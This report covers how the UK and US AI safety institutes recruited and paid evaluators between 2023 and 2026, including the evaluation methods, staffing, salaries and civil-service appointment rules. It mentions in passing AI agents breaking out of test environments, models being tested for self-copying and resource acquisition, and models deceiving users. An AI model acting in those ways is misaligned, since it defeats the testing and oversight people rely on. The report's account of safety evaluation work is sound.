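# How the UK and US AI safety institutes recruited evaluators, 2023–2025, and how training programmes responded

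## What the institutes were for and which people they needed

The UK and US AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence models for dangerous abilities. The UK founded its institute in November 2023, out of a taskforce it had announced that April, and the US announced its own at about the same time. Both have since changed their names. Their main work is evaluation, which means structured testing of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests) hold. An evaluator is anyone who designs, builds, runs or interprets these tests. Some are machine-learning engineers, while others know a field such as cybersecurity or biology. In 2023 very few people did this work for a living, and almost none of them worked for a government.

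### What an evaluation involves

To test how well a model can break into computers, an evaluator might build a small dummy network and hide a short string of text on one machine, in a file that only its administrator can open. The test is harmless because the network is cut off from the internet and the string is meaningless. The model gets a written description of the puzzle and a tool for running commands. It runs a command, reads the output, and picks the next command. If it submits the hidden string, a script marks the attempt as a success. The evaluator repeats the puzzle several times, because a model rarely does the same thing twice, and then moves on to harder puzzles, often ranked by how long a human expert needs to solve them.

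Results from many such puzzles can show a trend. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the length of some cyber tasks AI systems can complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months.

A single score can have several explanations. A model that solves two puzzles out of ten may lack the skill, but the command tool may also have cut it off too early, or a better prompt might have raised its score to eight. A model that solves all ten may have been trained on solutions that somebody posted online. To find out, someone who understands both language models and computer security has to read the record of each attempt.

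The puzzle is an example of an agent task, in which the model carries out a series of actions by itself. Other kinds of test need a simpler setup or more people. In *Our First Year*, the UK institute's account of its work up to November 2024, Ilott and Leung described automated sets of hundreds of questions, which quickly gauge what a model knows, and red-teaming, in which experts on a particular threat work through scenarios with the model in depth. The method that takes the most work is the human uplift study, which resembles a randomised drug trial. Novices or computer science undergraduates attempt a potentially harmful task with the help of an AI model, and the evaluators measure how much the help improves their results. By November 2024, the institute had evaluated 16 models.

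Evaluators can test what a model knows about a dangerous subject by asking about a harmless substitute. In TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, explained that if a model can give detailed experimental advice on a harmless virus, it can do the same for a dangerous one. This inference depends on the choice of virus, which requires a biologist's judgement.

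The institutes' evaluations do not certify that an AI system is safe. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined evaluations as "systematic assessments of an AI system's safety-relevant properties" and ruled out treating them as a pass/fail test. Irving explained to TIME that evaluations can find dangers but are too weak to rule them all out.

### Names, departments and legal position

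Ministers announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model of the kind behind ChatGPT.) The money was initially for computing infrastructure and public-service procurement rather than testing, with pilots in public services to follow within six months. Safety appeared in the announcement alongside economic growth and national capability. A taskforce on those lines would have needed procurement officers and software engineers, but few evaluators.

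On 18 June 2023 the UK government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair its AI Foundation Model Taskforce and made safety research a key focus ahead of an international summit that autumn (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). By September the mission had become "to build an AI research team that can evaluate risk," according to the taskforce's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). In November the evaluation and research work became the AI Safety Institute, while the parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), kept the task of finding uses for AI in public services.

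| Date | Body | Parent department | Power to compel AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce (UK) | DSIT | None |
| 7 September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce (UK, new name) | DSIT | None; companies had promised access to models |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute (UK, successor to the taskforce) | DSIT | None; voluntary access |
| November 2023, hiring from early 2024 | AI Safety Institute (US) | Department of Commerce, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | None; agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024 |
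| 14 February 2025 | AI Security Institute (UK, new name) | DSIT | None; voluntary access |
| 3 June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (US, successor to the US institute) | Department of Commerce, through NIST | None; voluntary access |

The institutes' new names in 2025 reflected a change of emphasis in both countries. Kyle (2025), then the UK technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the word "security" better fitted a focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. The UK institute gained a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the US institute's successor, CAISI, as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Evaluation continued, though.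 NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and collaborative research.

An institute that cannot demand a model has to give companies a reason to cooperate, which is why the last column of the table matters for recruitment. TIME's account of the UK negotiations shows how little bargaining power the government had. In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to promise access to their models before release, but nobody had settled what access meant. Officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. The companies refused, and the officials dropped the request once they saw they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. The two sides then reached a compromise in which the companies would keep no logs of the government's tests and the testers would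 type in nothing classified.

That bargain probably shaped hiring as well. A team that can test a model only from outside needs people who are good at questioning it and giving it tasks, and has less use for people who study the internals of networks. In January 2025 TIME reported that the UK institute still lacked the expertise, access and infrastructure to search the weights of frontier models for dangers.

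Access to models has stayed voluntary and sometimes precarious. In May 2024 a House of Commons committee called the UK institute's lack of access to developers' future models a "major concern", Research Professional News reported. In September 2026 the White House asked for American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK institute tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The UK government has since moved towards legal powers, tabling an amendment to a cybersecurity bill in October 2026. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies and require them to test their models. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it more narrowly, focusing on learning how AI-related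 cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation still to come. A month later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

CAISI's position is no more secure. In June 2026, three years after the UK taskforce began hiring, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House panel had advanced a bill to establish the centre in law. In July 2026, the UK government broke up DSIT and moved the UK institute into the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

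### The staff that the work requires

The security puzzle illustrates most of the roles the institutes needed to fill. Someone has to decide which ability is worth measuring and then find a way to elicit the model's full performance. This is work for a machine-learning researcher, and it is easy to do badly. The government's founding paper for the institute listed evaluators' tendency to underestimate what a system can do as a research problem in its own right.

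Research engineers build the dummy network, connect the model to it, write the scoring script and keep hundreds of attempts running at once. They are software engineers who know machine learning well enough to build experiments. Ilott and Leung estimated that building the UK institute's tests took thousands of hours. The engineers also produced Inspect, the institute's software library for building and running evaluations. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* announced in May 2024 that Inspect was open source. Engineers' mistakes can be serious. The parliamentary committee's 2026 report listed AI agents breaking out of test environments among the incidents that had damaged public trust.

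Domain specialists write the questions and judge the answers, because a machine-learning researcher usually cannot tell a laboratory protocol that would work from one that only looks plausible. The state had an advantage over every other employer here because, according to the founding paper, tests that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments can use. Uplift studies also need people trained in experiments on human beings, who know how to recruit participants and how many a study needs.

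The results then have to reach somebody who can act on them. The institute has no say over whether a company releases a model and publishes only part of what it finds, so a test achieves very little if no minister, official or company understands it. TIME wrote in 2025 that the institute had not yet proved that its testing made AI systems safer. The institute therefore also needs people who can turn success rates into advice without leaving out the uncertainty. The AI Security Institute now lists more than 100 technical staff alongside policy, operations and strategy teams whose members came from Downing Street, the national security community and private companies.

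Of these people, machine-learning researchers and research engineers were the hardest to find, because the UK government had too few and AI companies also wanted them. The government already had many policy advisers, and its intelligence agencies had their own experts on weapons and cyber-attacks. The director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, sat on the taskforce's advisory board.

### Who could do the work in mid-2023

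When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT, the department responsible for AI, had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. The researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience in the field and had paused a PhD to join that April. The figure comes from Hogarth's own progress report, which was also a recruitment pitch, and it covers only one department.

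The pool of evaluators outside government was also small. According to the founding paper, only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, most of this work took place inside the top AI companies, and no outsider could verify the results. The taskforce objected that the companies were "marking their own homework."

The taskforce's first list of partners gives a rough idea of who else was available. It named six organisations: ARC Evals, Redwood Research, RAND, Trail of Bits, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for AI Safety. Most of them mainly did other work, such as cybersecurity consulting at Trail of Bits or public participation in technology at the Collective Intelligence Project. ARC Evals, a nonprofit later renamed METR, came closest to already doing the institutes' job. It had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test, before release, whether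 their models could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. Even among the partners, some of the experience came from the AI companies. Heidy Khlaaf, who would lead Trail of Bits' work with the taskforce, had earlier led the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model.

A government that hires from a pool like this mostly moves evaluators from one employer to another, so increasing their number requires training new ones.

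### The training programmes and the claim about them

AI safety training programmes are courses, bootcamps and mentored fellowships that prepare people for work on the risks of advanced AI. Nonprofits run most of them with charitable funding, and many of their students already have a technical degree or a job in software. BlueDot Impact ran an introductory course based on readings and group discussion. ARENA, a bootcamp in London, taught programmers to build and study neural networks. MATS, a fellowship, paired each participant with an established researcher for a months-long project.

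Before 2024 these programmes mostly taught alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. ARENA's students built a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and traced its internal workings. They also learned reinforcement learning, or training by reward. A few MATS mentors already supervised projects that measured what models could do. Students might come across evaluation, but programmes seldom set out to train evaluators. ARENA added a week on evaluation in 2024.

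By then both institutes were hiring, and their vacancies may have changed what the programmes taught, an effect called pull here. An institute could hire a programme's graduates directly, and the programme, seeing where they went, could teach more of what got them hired. If this happened, records should show graduates on the institutes' staff and programmes counting those hires.

The institutes could instead have influenced what people taught and studied by signalling that evaluation was a career, even if they hired few graduates. In June 2023 Hogarth publicly asked AI specialists and safety researchers to get in touch, mentioning the £100 million. An unaffiliated reader copied the appeal to the Effective Altruism Forum, which many people in AI safety read, under the title *UK foundation model task force expression of interest*. Someone planning a course or choosing a specialism could have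 seen the appeal and concluded that evaluation was a career, without applying. Signalling is much harder to trace than hiring, and AI companies and nonprofits were sending the same signal with their own vacancies.

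## Attracting the first researchers to the UK taskforce

Hogarth became chair in June 2023, and the taskforce was due to show its first results at the summit that opened on 1 November. That was too little time to train new evaluators, so he had to find people who already understood advanced models. These people had other jobs, some extremely well paid, and some reason to doubt that a ministry could do serious research. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had said in May that there was "no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth quoted the remark in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report and disagreed with it.

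### Famous names first

That report, from 7 September, opened by announcing an advisory board. Researchers would have recognised two of its members, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who used to run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. Joining an advisory board is a much smaller commitment than taking a job, so the taskforce could announce these names while it still had few staff. Their involvement probably reassured candidates who knew nothing about DSIT.

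Well-known researchers were harder to recruit. In *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report, Hogarth (2024) recalled that when he and Rajkumar were hiring in July 2023, a potential recruit told them they might find some good people but doubted they would ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving. Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was best known for debate, a proposed way of aligning AI systems more capable than people. He left DeepMind for the institute that December and started work in April 2024, according to *Reflections on AISI*, his 2026 post announcing his departure. Hogarth was already using Irving's name to attract applicants in February 2024, when he listed the institute's vacancies and invited researchers who wanted to work with Irving and its other leaders to apply.

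By May 2024 the chief technology officer was Jade Leung, who had joined the previous October from OpenAI. There she led work on how companies and governments should control artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most mental work. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, was a career official from the prime minister's private office. Hogarth, the chair, valued Ilott's record of recruiting teams. Hogarth was still learning the civil service's vocabulary and needed someone who knew how to get a hire approved.

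By September 2023 the team also included less famous researchers who had worked at Microsoft, DeepMind, and three much smaller organisations: Redwood Research, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the Center for AI Safety.

### Part-time academics and early departures

The taskforce could recruit senior academics without asking them to give up their university careers. Yarin Gal, who ran a machine-learning group at Oxford, became research director in September 2023 and kept his associate professorship. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research programme. In February 2024 Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who had begun working with DeepMind when it was a small start-up, joined to lead research on AI's effects on society. The AI Security Institute's *About* page still describes him as the head of his Oxford laboratory.

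Such arrangements risk losing researchers to their other jobs. Two of the researchers whose appointments Hogarth had publicised had left by February 2024.

Krueger left after six months to return to academia and AI safety advocacy, according to Hogarth. This fits the first progress report, which had promised his help only in the run-up to the summit. According to Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger has since called many of the methods "silly" and "BS", and his new organisation, Evitable, campaigns to stop the race to build superintelligence. He made these criticisms after leaving, so they are weak evidence about why he left. But they suggest a problem with recruiting by mission, which is that some people alarmed enough to join will be too alarmed to settle for measurement.

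The reasons for Rumman Chowdhury's departure are less clear. She ran Humane Intelligence and had previously led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team. On 30 October 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce announced that she would work on safety infrastructure and on evaluating harms to society. Fourteen weeks later Hogarth wrote that they had agreed to find other ways of collaborating, "in part" so that she could concentrate on her other projects. "In part" implies at least one other reason, which he did not give.

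Rajkumar, the department's original lone researcher, left the civil service in August 2024 (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, 2024). The rest of the early leadership stayed longer. The AI Security Institute's *AISI Team* page still listed Leung, Irving, Summerfield and Gal after the institute changed its name in February 2025.

### Partner organisations in place of staff

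The taskforce could not hire people with some skills in time at any salary, so it partnered with organisations that already had those skills. It had six partners in September 2023, 11 by the end of October and more than 20 by February 2024.

The taskforce added partners to fill gaps in its team. Gryphon Scientific was a biosecurity consultancy. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests whether models deceive their users, advised on how people might lose control of AI systems. OpenMined built software that would let researchers in different governments and organisations work together on safety. Pattern Labs, Fuzzy Labs and FutureHouse, which joined after the summit, helped build the evaluations. The Collective Intelligence Project gave advice, and its two founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, joined on secondment (a temporary loan between employers) to develop tests of AI's social effects.

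Partnerships let the taskforce start testing before it had a full team, but they also made it difficult to tell how much of the new expertise belonged to the government. The second progress report credited hundreds of papers at leading conferences to "our research team and partners", and one of the three recent works that Hogarth picked out came from the Collective Intelligence Project. This mattered because the taskforce's stated purpose was to give the government its own capability, and the government might not keep a partner's expertise after the partnership ended.

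The taskforce's partnerships did not enlarge the pool of evaluators, at least at first. Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety were partners of the taskforce and had also employed some of its staff, so the government was drawing on the same small organisations for both staff and partners. Over a longer period, the partnerships may have enlarged the pool, because organisations with government work have to find people to do it. Some of the UK's demand for evaluators therefore probably appeared as vacancies at nonprofits and contractors.

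The institute kept using outsiders after its own team grew. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung described an open call for research collaborators and a cash bounty for new evaluations.

### What the taskforce could offer

According to TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), salaries for the world's leading machine-learning researchers could reach several million dollars a year, far more than civil-service pay scales allow. Hogarth, who worked unpaid, told TIME that people were taking "a real pay cut" to join. He said that neither budget nor competition from technology companies had been a barrier to recruitment, because a community of researchers was "waiting for an opportunity to do this kind of public service".

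Seven weeks later he sounded much less relaxed. In the second progress report, he wrote that persuading leading researchers to join was now the hardest challenge the taskforce had faced. It had to compete with the prestige and learning opportunities of the top AI organisations as well as their pay. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote.

Both statements may have been true. If a few dozen people had been hoping for years that a government would take AI risk seriously, they would have joined first, with little persuasion, and the next few dozen would have needed more. But the statements also had different purposes, since in September Hogarth was telling a magazine's readers that the project was working, while in October he was appealing to researchers who had not yet applied.

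Hogarth offered recruits resources as well as a mission. The taskforce's first progress report set the ambitious goal of giving government researchers the same resources for safety work that they would find at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. When TIME asked that summer what access to models the government had secured, Hogarth declined to give details, and the companies never handed over their weights. The data science team at 10 Downing Street helped to supply the first computing infrastructure, but Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer that Hogarth advertised to candidates in October 2023, had not yet been built. The offer has since improved, and the institute now lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities and access to leading models before release.

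Influence seems to have mattered more than pay to the people who explained their decisions. Perrigo wrote in a 2024 profile for TIME that Leung took "a big pay cut" when she left OpenAI. She moved because she believed that decisions about powerful AI should rest with a body that represents the public, and that this body must be outside the companies that build the systems.

Irving made the fullest case for moving in *Why I joined AISI*, which the AI Security Institute published on 3 October 2024, six months after he started there. He argued that every existing technical approach to safety still had to pass conceptual or experimental milestones before anyone could rely on it, and that researchers had known about many of these problems for years without solving them. He was hopeful that good solutions would come, given enough time, but he thought AI was advancing faster and that market pressure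 pushed companies towards speed even where their leaders meant well. Governments could help companies to slow down together, he argued, but only if governments understood the risks.

Irving wrote that all safety work was short of people, but the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, especially among senior researchers. He therefore expected to achieve more at the institute than on a company's safety team. He thought it would be bad if every safety researcher moved into policy-related work, but at the time too few had. He had asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice.

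Irving also had a personal reason for moving to government. Safety research inside an AI company can speed up AI development as well as make it safer. He thought this trade-off was worth making in many cases, but living with it every day had made him uneasy, and he found government work a relief.

Much of this depends on governments acting on what they learn, which was still in doubt when he wrote. A sceptic could also object that a researcher inside a company can change a model directly, whereas one in government can only advise. Irving took this seriously enough to believe, when he left DeepMind, that he was setting technical safety research aside. In his 2026 post, he recalled thinking that companies were better places for most of the research he would have wanted to do, because they had deeper access to models and could work at larger scale, a view he had come to regard as "a bad take".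 Hogarth's offer of company-level resources can therefore hardly have been what attracted Irving, the institute's most celebrated recruit.

Irving did not join the taskforce for the evaluation work. Before joining, he asked what he would work on if others already had evaluations covered. The reply was "What do you think?", and he filled a whiteboard with topics. By October 2024 he was spending most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough in a given setting.

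The institute could also attract people at the start of their careers. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that the head of its red team, Xander Davies, is a 25-year-old American who joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. At most large employers, a young researcher would have waited much longer to lead a team. Other staff described their time at the institute as a "tour of duty", which suggests they expected to return to better-paid work.

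All these accounts come from people who accepted, and several appeared in material meant to attract more applicants. Researchers who turned the institute down had little reason to write about it. The accounts are good evidence that mission and influence could outweigh money for some senior people, but they are little help in estimating how many others the pay deterred.

### From a web form to open adverts

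At first, the taskforce did much of its recruiting through personal networks and an online expression-of-interest form. On a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area in autumn 2023, Hogarth learned that AI researchers he did not know about had been privately urging their contacts to join. Such networks work quickly but mainly reach people who already know each other.

Engineers who had never met anyone in AI safety could now come across vacancies through public adverts. The second progress report linked to LinkedIn adverts for senior research engineers and senior software engineers. In February 2024 the institute was seeking a head of engineering, senior research scientists, and leaders for its teams on cyber-attacks and safeguards. By May it was recruiting research engineers and research scientists across its London teams and had opened its own website, partly to carry its vacancies. *Jobs at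 the AI Safety Institute*, a notice in the electronics trade publication Electronic Specifier, directed readers to the government's Civil Service Jobs site.

The institute also sought staff abroad. In May 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit people who lived there, and a partnership with Canada that would let the two countries' institutes lend each other staff. Before the institute changed its name in 2025, its head of engineering, Kwamina Orleans-Pobee, chaired a panel on AI safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The British government's Global Talent Network helped set up the event, and the network's US director told the audience that she was there to convince them to live and work in the UK, according to a transcript from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory.

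On 28 May 2024 the Commons science committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team and urged the next government to let it recruit the staff it needed, Research Professional News reported.

### Counting years of experience

Hogarth measured his progress by adding up the years each member of the research team had worked on frontier AI. The total was three years in June 2023, when Rajkumar was the only researcher. It passed 50 after 11 weeks and stood at 150 on 30 October. It had reached 168 by early February 2024, when Hogarth called the measure the institute's "core KPI" (key performance indicator).

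These totals of experience are a poor guide to the size of the team. When the taskforce announced in October that it had "tripled the capacity" of its research team, it meant that the researchers' combined experience had grown from 50 years to 150. In an undated answer on the website Parallel Parliament, a minister said the taskforce had 14 researchers. The answer probably dates from September to November 2023, the only period when the taskforce used that name. Fourteen researchers would average under four years of experience each if the total were 50 years, and almost 11 if it were 150.

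Hogarth also wrote in the February report that the institute had taken on 23 technical researchers, which allows a better estimate. Dividing 168 years by 23 gives an average of 7.3 years per person. However, the two figures may not cover the same people. For example, the total might include part-time research directors who were not among the 23. If 28 people had contributed to it, the average would fall to six years.

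The team was experienced for such a young field, and measuring it by total years of experience favoured senior recruits. One recruit with ten years of experience raised the total as much as five recruits with two years each, even though evaluation involves a lot of building and five people can build and run far more tests than one. A training programme graduate with six months of research experience would have added 0.3% to the February total. A biologist with 20 years in biosecurity might have added nothing, if the institute interpreted "frontier AI" strictly.

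The figure was also imprecise. In February 2024 Hogarth credited Irving with eight years in machine learning, but in October Irving wrote that he had been working on AI and machine learning for ten. The total also grows as people stay in their jobs. Twenty researchers together gain five years of experience every three months, which could explain more than a quarter of the rise from 150 to 168 years.

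There was a case for measuring recruitment by total experience in 2023. The taskforce had a few months to produce results and nobody to supervise beginners, so a small group of experienced researchers was more useful than a larger group of novices. It could also have easily inflated its headcount by hiring generalists. A large total of experience may have helped convince other senior researchers that they would have colleagues worth joining.

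Total experience was a much less suitable measure for an organisation that had to run many tests at once. In the February report Hogarth also set a target of 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024, towards which a new graduate counts as much as a veteran. The May report gave a headcount but did not total the researchers' experience.

### How large the team became

| Date | Total years of experience | Technical team | Partner organisations |
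|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 | Not given |
| 7 September 2023 | Over 50 | Not given | 6 |
| 30 October 2023 | 150 | Not given | 11 |
| 5 February 2024 | 168 | 23 | Over 20 |
| 20 May 2024 | Not given | Over 30 | Not given |
| June 2026 | Not given | Over 100 | Not given |

Even after the first rush of hiring, researchers were a small part of the government's AI workforce. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records DSIT's most senior official, Sarah Munby, telling MPs in December 2023 that about 120 of the department's staff of a little over 2,000 worked in dedicated AI teams. The 23 technical researchers in post the following February would have made up about a fifth of that 120.

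After May 2024 the institute became vaguer about its size. Its first-anniversary post that November mentioned hiring but gave no headcount, although the deadline for the target was weeks away. In a July 2025 answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) page, a minister, Feryal Clark, wrote that the institute had one of the world's largest teams dedicated to AI security, with recruits from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but she gave no number. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, wrote only that the team had grown.

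*Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute's June 2026 advert for a new director, describes an organisation of approximately 200 staff, of whom over 100 are technical. The New York Times had reported in May that the institute had roughly 100 employees in all, but that figure almost certainly covers only the technical staff, since the institute could hardly have doubled in size in a month.

The institute probably finished 2024 near the bottom of its target range of 50 to 60. If the technical team grew steadily from just over 30 in May 2024 to just over 100 in June 2026, it gained nearly three people a month and had about 52 at the end of 2024. Extending the slower pace of February to May 2024 gives about 48. The actual number may have been higher, because the team could have passed 100 well before June 2026, or lower, because "technical staff" is a looser category than "technical researchers".

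## Paying and appointing specialists under UK civil-service rules

DSIT, the UK institute's parent department, had to appoint and pay recruits as civil servants. Civil-service pay scales stopped far below what AI companies offered, and the appointment rules were slow. DSIT used a special allowance to pay above the scales, but the higher salaries triggered extra appointment rules.

### Base salary plus technical allowance

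DSIT pays each technical specialist a base salary in line with civil-service scales, plus a technical allowance for scarce skills. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 advert for AI researchers, lists five levels. The middle one, Level 5, has a base of £61,620 and an allowance of £43,380 to £53,380, for a total of £105,000 to £115,000. The allowance is paid together with the base salary. On its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the institute tells applicants that they can spend it however they like, presumably because some had mistaken it for an expenses budget.

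The allowance does not count towards the pension, so the employer contributes 28.97% of base salary only, which at Level 5 is £17,851 a year. If the allowance counted, the contribution would be £12,600 to £15,500 higher.

| Level | Total salary, 2025 and 2026 | Base, 2025 | Base, 2026 | Allowance, 2026 | Employer's pension contribution, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,545 |
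| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,613 |

The 2025 figures come from a jobs site's copies of AI Security Institute adverts. Between the two years, base salaries rose by 8% to 12%, but the institute cut allowances by the same amount in pounds. Specialists' total pay therefore stayed the same, though their pension contributions rose slightly.

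### How the pay compared

In November 2023 the institute advertised salaries of £85,000 to £135,000, while the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000, according to The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*. One of these jobs, leading the analysis of safeguards, had a base salary of £54,710 and an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290, so the allowance could be larger than the base salary.

The London average includes many clerical workers, so other government technologists are a fairer comparison. DSIT's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) offered £65,000 to £135,000. On the same website, the courts service was advertising for a senior software developer at £54,358 to £66,670, a maximum only £1,670 above the institute's minimum.

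By 2026 the institute's range had widened to between £65,000 and £145,000 because it had added a junior level below the 2023 range and a senior one above it. The 2023 range matches what are now Levels 4 to 6. The rates for those levels have not changed, so after inflation the institute was offering specialists at those levels less in 2026 than in 2023. Senior civil servants received a 5% rise in April 2024 alone, according to the Civil Service's *SCS pay 2024 Practitioner Guide* (2024).

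Specialists were still well paid by government standards. In March 2026 the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* advert offered £81,000 to £117,800 for someone to sit on the executive committee and run recruitment, finance and security. A Level 7 specialist earned at least £27,000 more than the top of that range. The department's director general for AI, two grades above a deputy director, was to be paid £174,000 (Dunton, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*). Pension contributions offset some of the specialists' advantage. A deputy director on £81,000 has no allowance, so the employer contributes £23,465, more than it does for a specialist on £145,000.

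Company pay is harder to establish. In November 2023 OpenAI and DeepMind described pay in their adverts only as "competitive", so The Stack cited a 2018 newspaper report that OpenAI was paying researchers over $1 million. That is several times the top of the institute's range, but the figure was five years old and probably described the company's most senior people. TIME's 2023 estimate of up to several million dollars was also for the world's leading researchers. A newly qualified engineer choosing between London employers would have faced a smaller gap, though nobody has published its size.

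The best evidence for 2026 is indirect. In the middle of that year the institute advertised a £44,620 post for a pay specialist, the *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, because its labour market "looks very different from most of the Civil Service". The job included work on the technical allowance, and the institute described this work as a top priority for its director and chief technical officer. So almost three years after the first adverts, the allowance had not solved the institute's pay problem.

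### Fair and open competition

Section 10 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires departments to select civil servants on merit, through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, explains what this means in practice.

The Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* requires a department to advertise the job publicly and let anyone apply. A panel of at least two people judges every candidate against the same published criteria, ranks those who could do the job, and offers it to the highest-ranked candidate. If the department wants to pay over 20% more than the advertised salary, it must ask the Commission first, because better candidates might have applied had they known about the higher salary.

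These rules are sensible protections against favouritism, but they are awkward for an employer trying to recruit a few dozen people who already have good jobs. An official who meets an outstanding engineer at a conference cannot offer them a job until they have applied, waited for the closing date and ranked first. The official also cannot freely outbid a company that wants to hire the same engineer.

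Section 12 of the 2010 Act provides a way out, by allowing exceptions that the needs of the civil service justify. The Commission has defined ten of them, and three could cover an AI specialist:

- Exception 1 allows temporary appointments where urgency, or the short life of the job, makes a full competition impractical.
- Exception 3 allows secondments from outside employers.
- Exception 4 allows the appointment of people with highly specialist skills that the civil service lacks, where a competition would probably not find them in time.

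Each of these exceptions lasts up to two years unless the Commission agrees to more. Departments can usually apply them without asking the Commission, but they need its approval beforehand if the salary reaches the minimum for Senior Civil Service pay band 2 (the director grade), however junior the post. That minimum was £98,000 from April 2024.

No specialist's base salary is close to the £98,000 threshold. But the Commission's published lists of appointments at this level include research engineers and software engineers, so it must be counting the technical allowance as well, which puts everyone at Level 5 or above over the threshold. In effect, to pay an experienced engineer £105,000 without a competition, the institute needed the same permission as a department bringing in a director.

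### Class approvals

A department that seeks approval for one person at a time must write a business case for each, after finding the candidate and before making a firm offer. With a class approval, the department makes a single request. The Commission agrees in advance to a fixed number of appointments of a defined type, and the department fills them as it finds people.

Before the November 2023 summit, when the institute did not yet exist, DSIT asked to bring secondees into the UK taskforce at salaries above the threshold. It argued that their skills were rare in the civil service, that it needed people urgently, and that nobody knew how long the roles would last. In its 2023–24 annual report, the Civil Service Commission said it had granted a class approval for a defined number of posts.

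In 2024 the institute returned to the Civil Service Commission with a larger problem. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), DSIT argued that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent strategic goal and that the roles needed AI skills that could not be found elsewhere in government. The candidates were also among the most sought-after in their fields and used to fast hiring. The Commission wrote that their industry normally takes one week from application to onboarding.

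The Commission responded with what it called a pilot of a "novel approach". That description somewhat overstates the novelty, since there had already been a class approval in 2023 and the 2018 principles mentioned excepting whole "classes of appointment". The pilot seems to have been new in using class approvals for an organisation's continuing recruitment, as the 2023 approval had covered a single event.

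Under the pilot, the institute could at first recruit a small number of people, in specified types of role, and had to give candidates both technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reported regularly to the Commission, which checked that it was keeping to the conditions. When the Commission was satisfied, it raised the number of appointments DSIT could make this way, an arrangement it described as "earned autonomy".

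The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 33 people whom departments reported between April and October 2025. The institute had appointed 15 of them, more than any other body, all under Exception 1 for 24 months. These 15 included research engineers, software engineers, a head of testing and a head of alignment. The other 18 were secondees.

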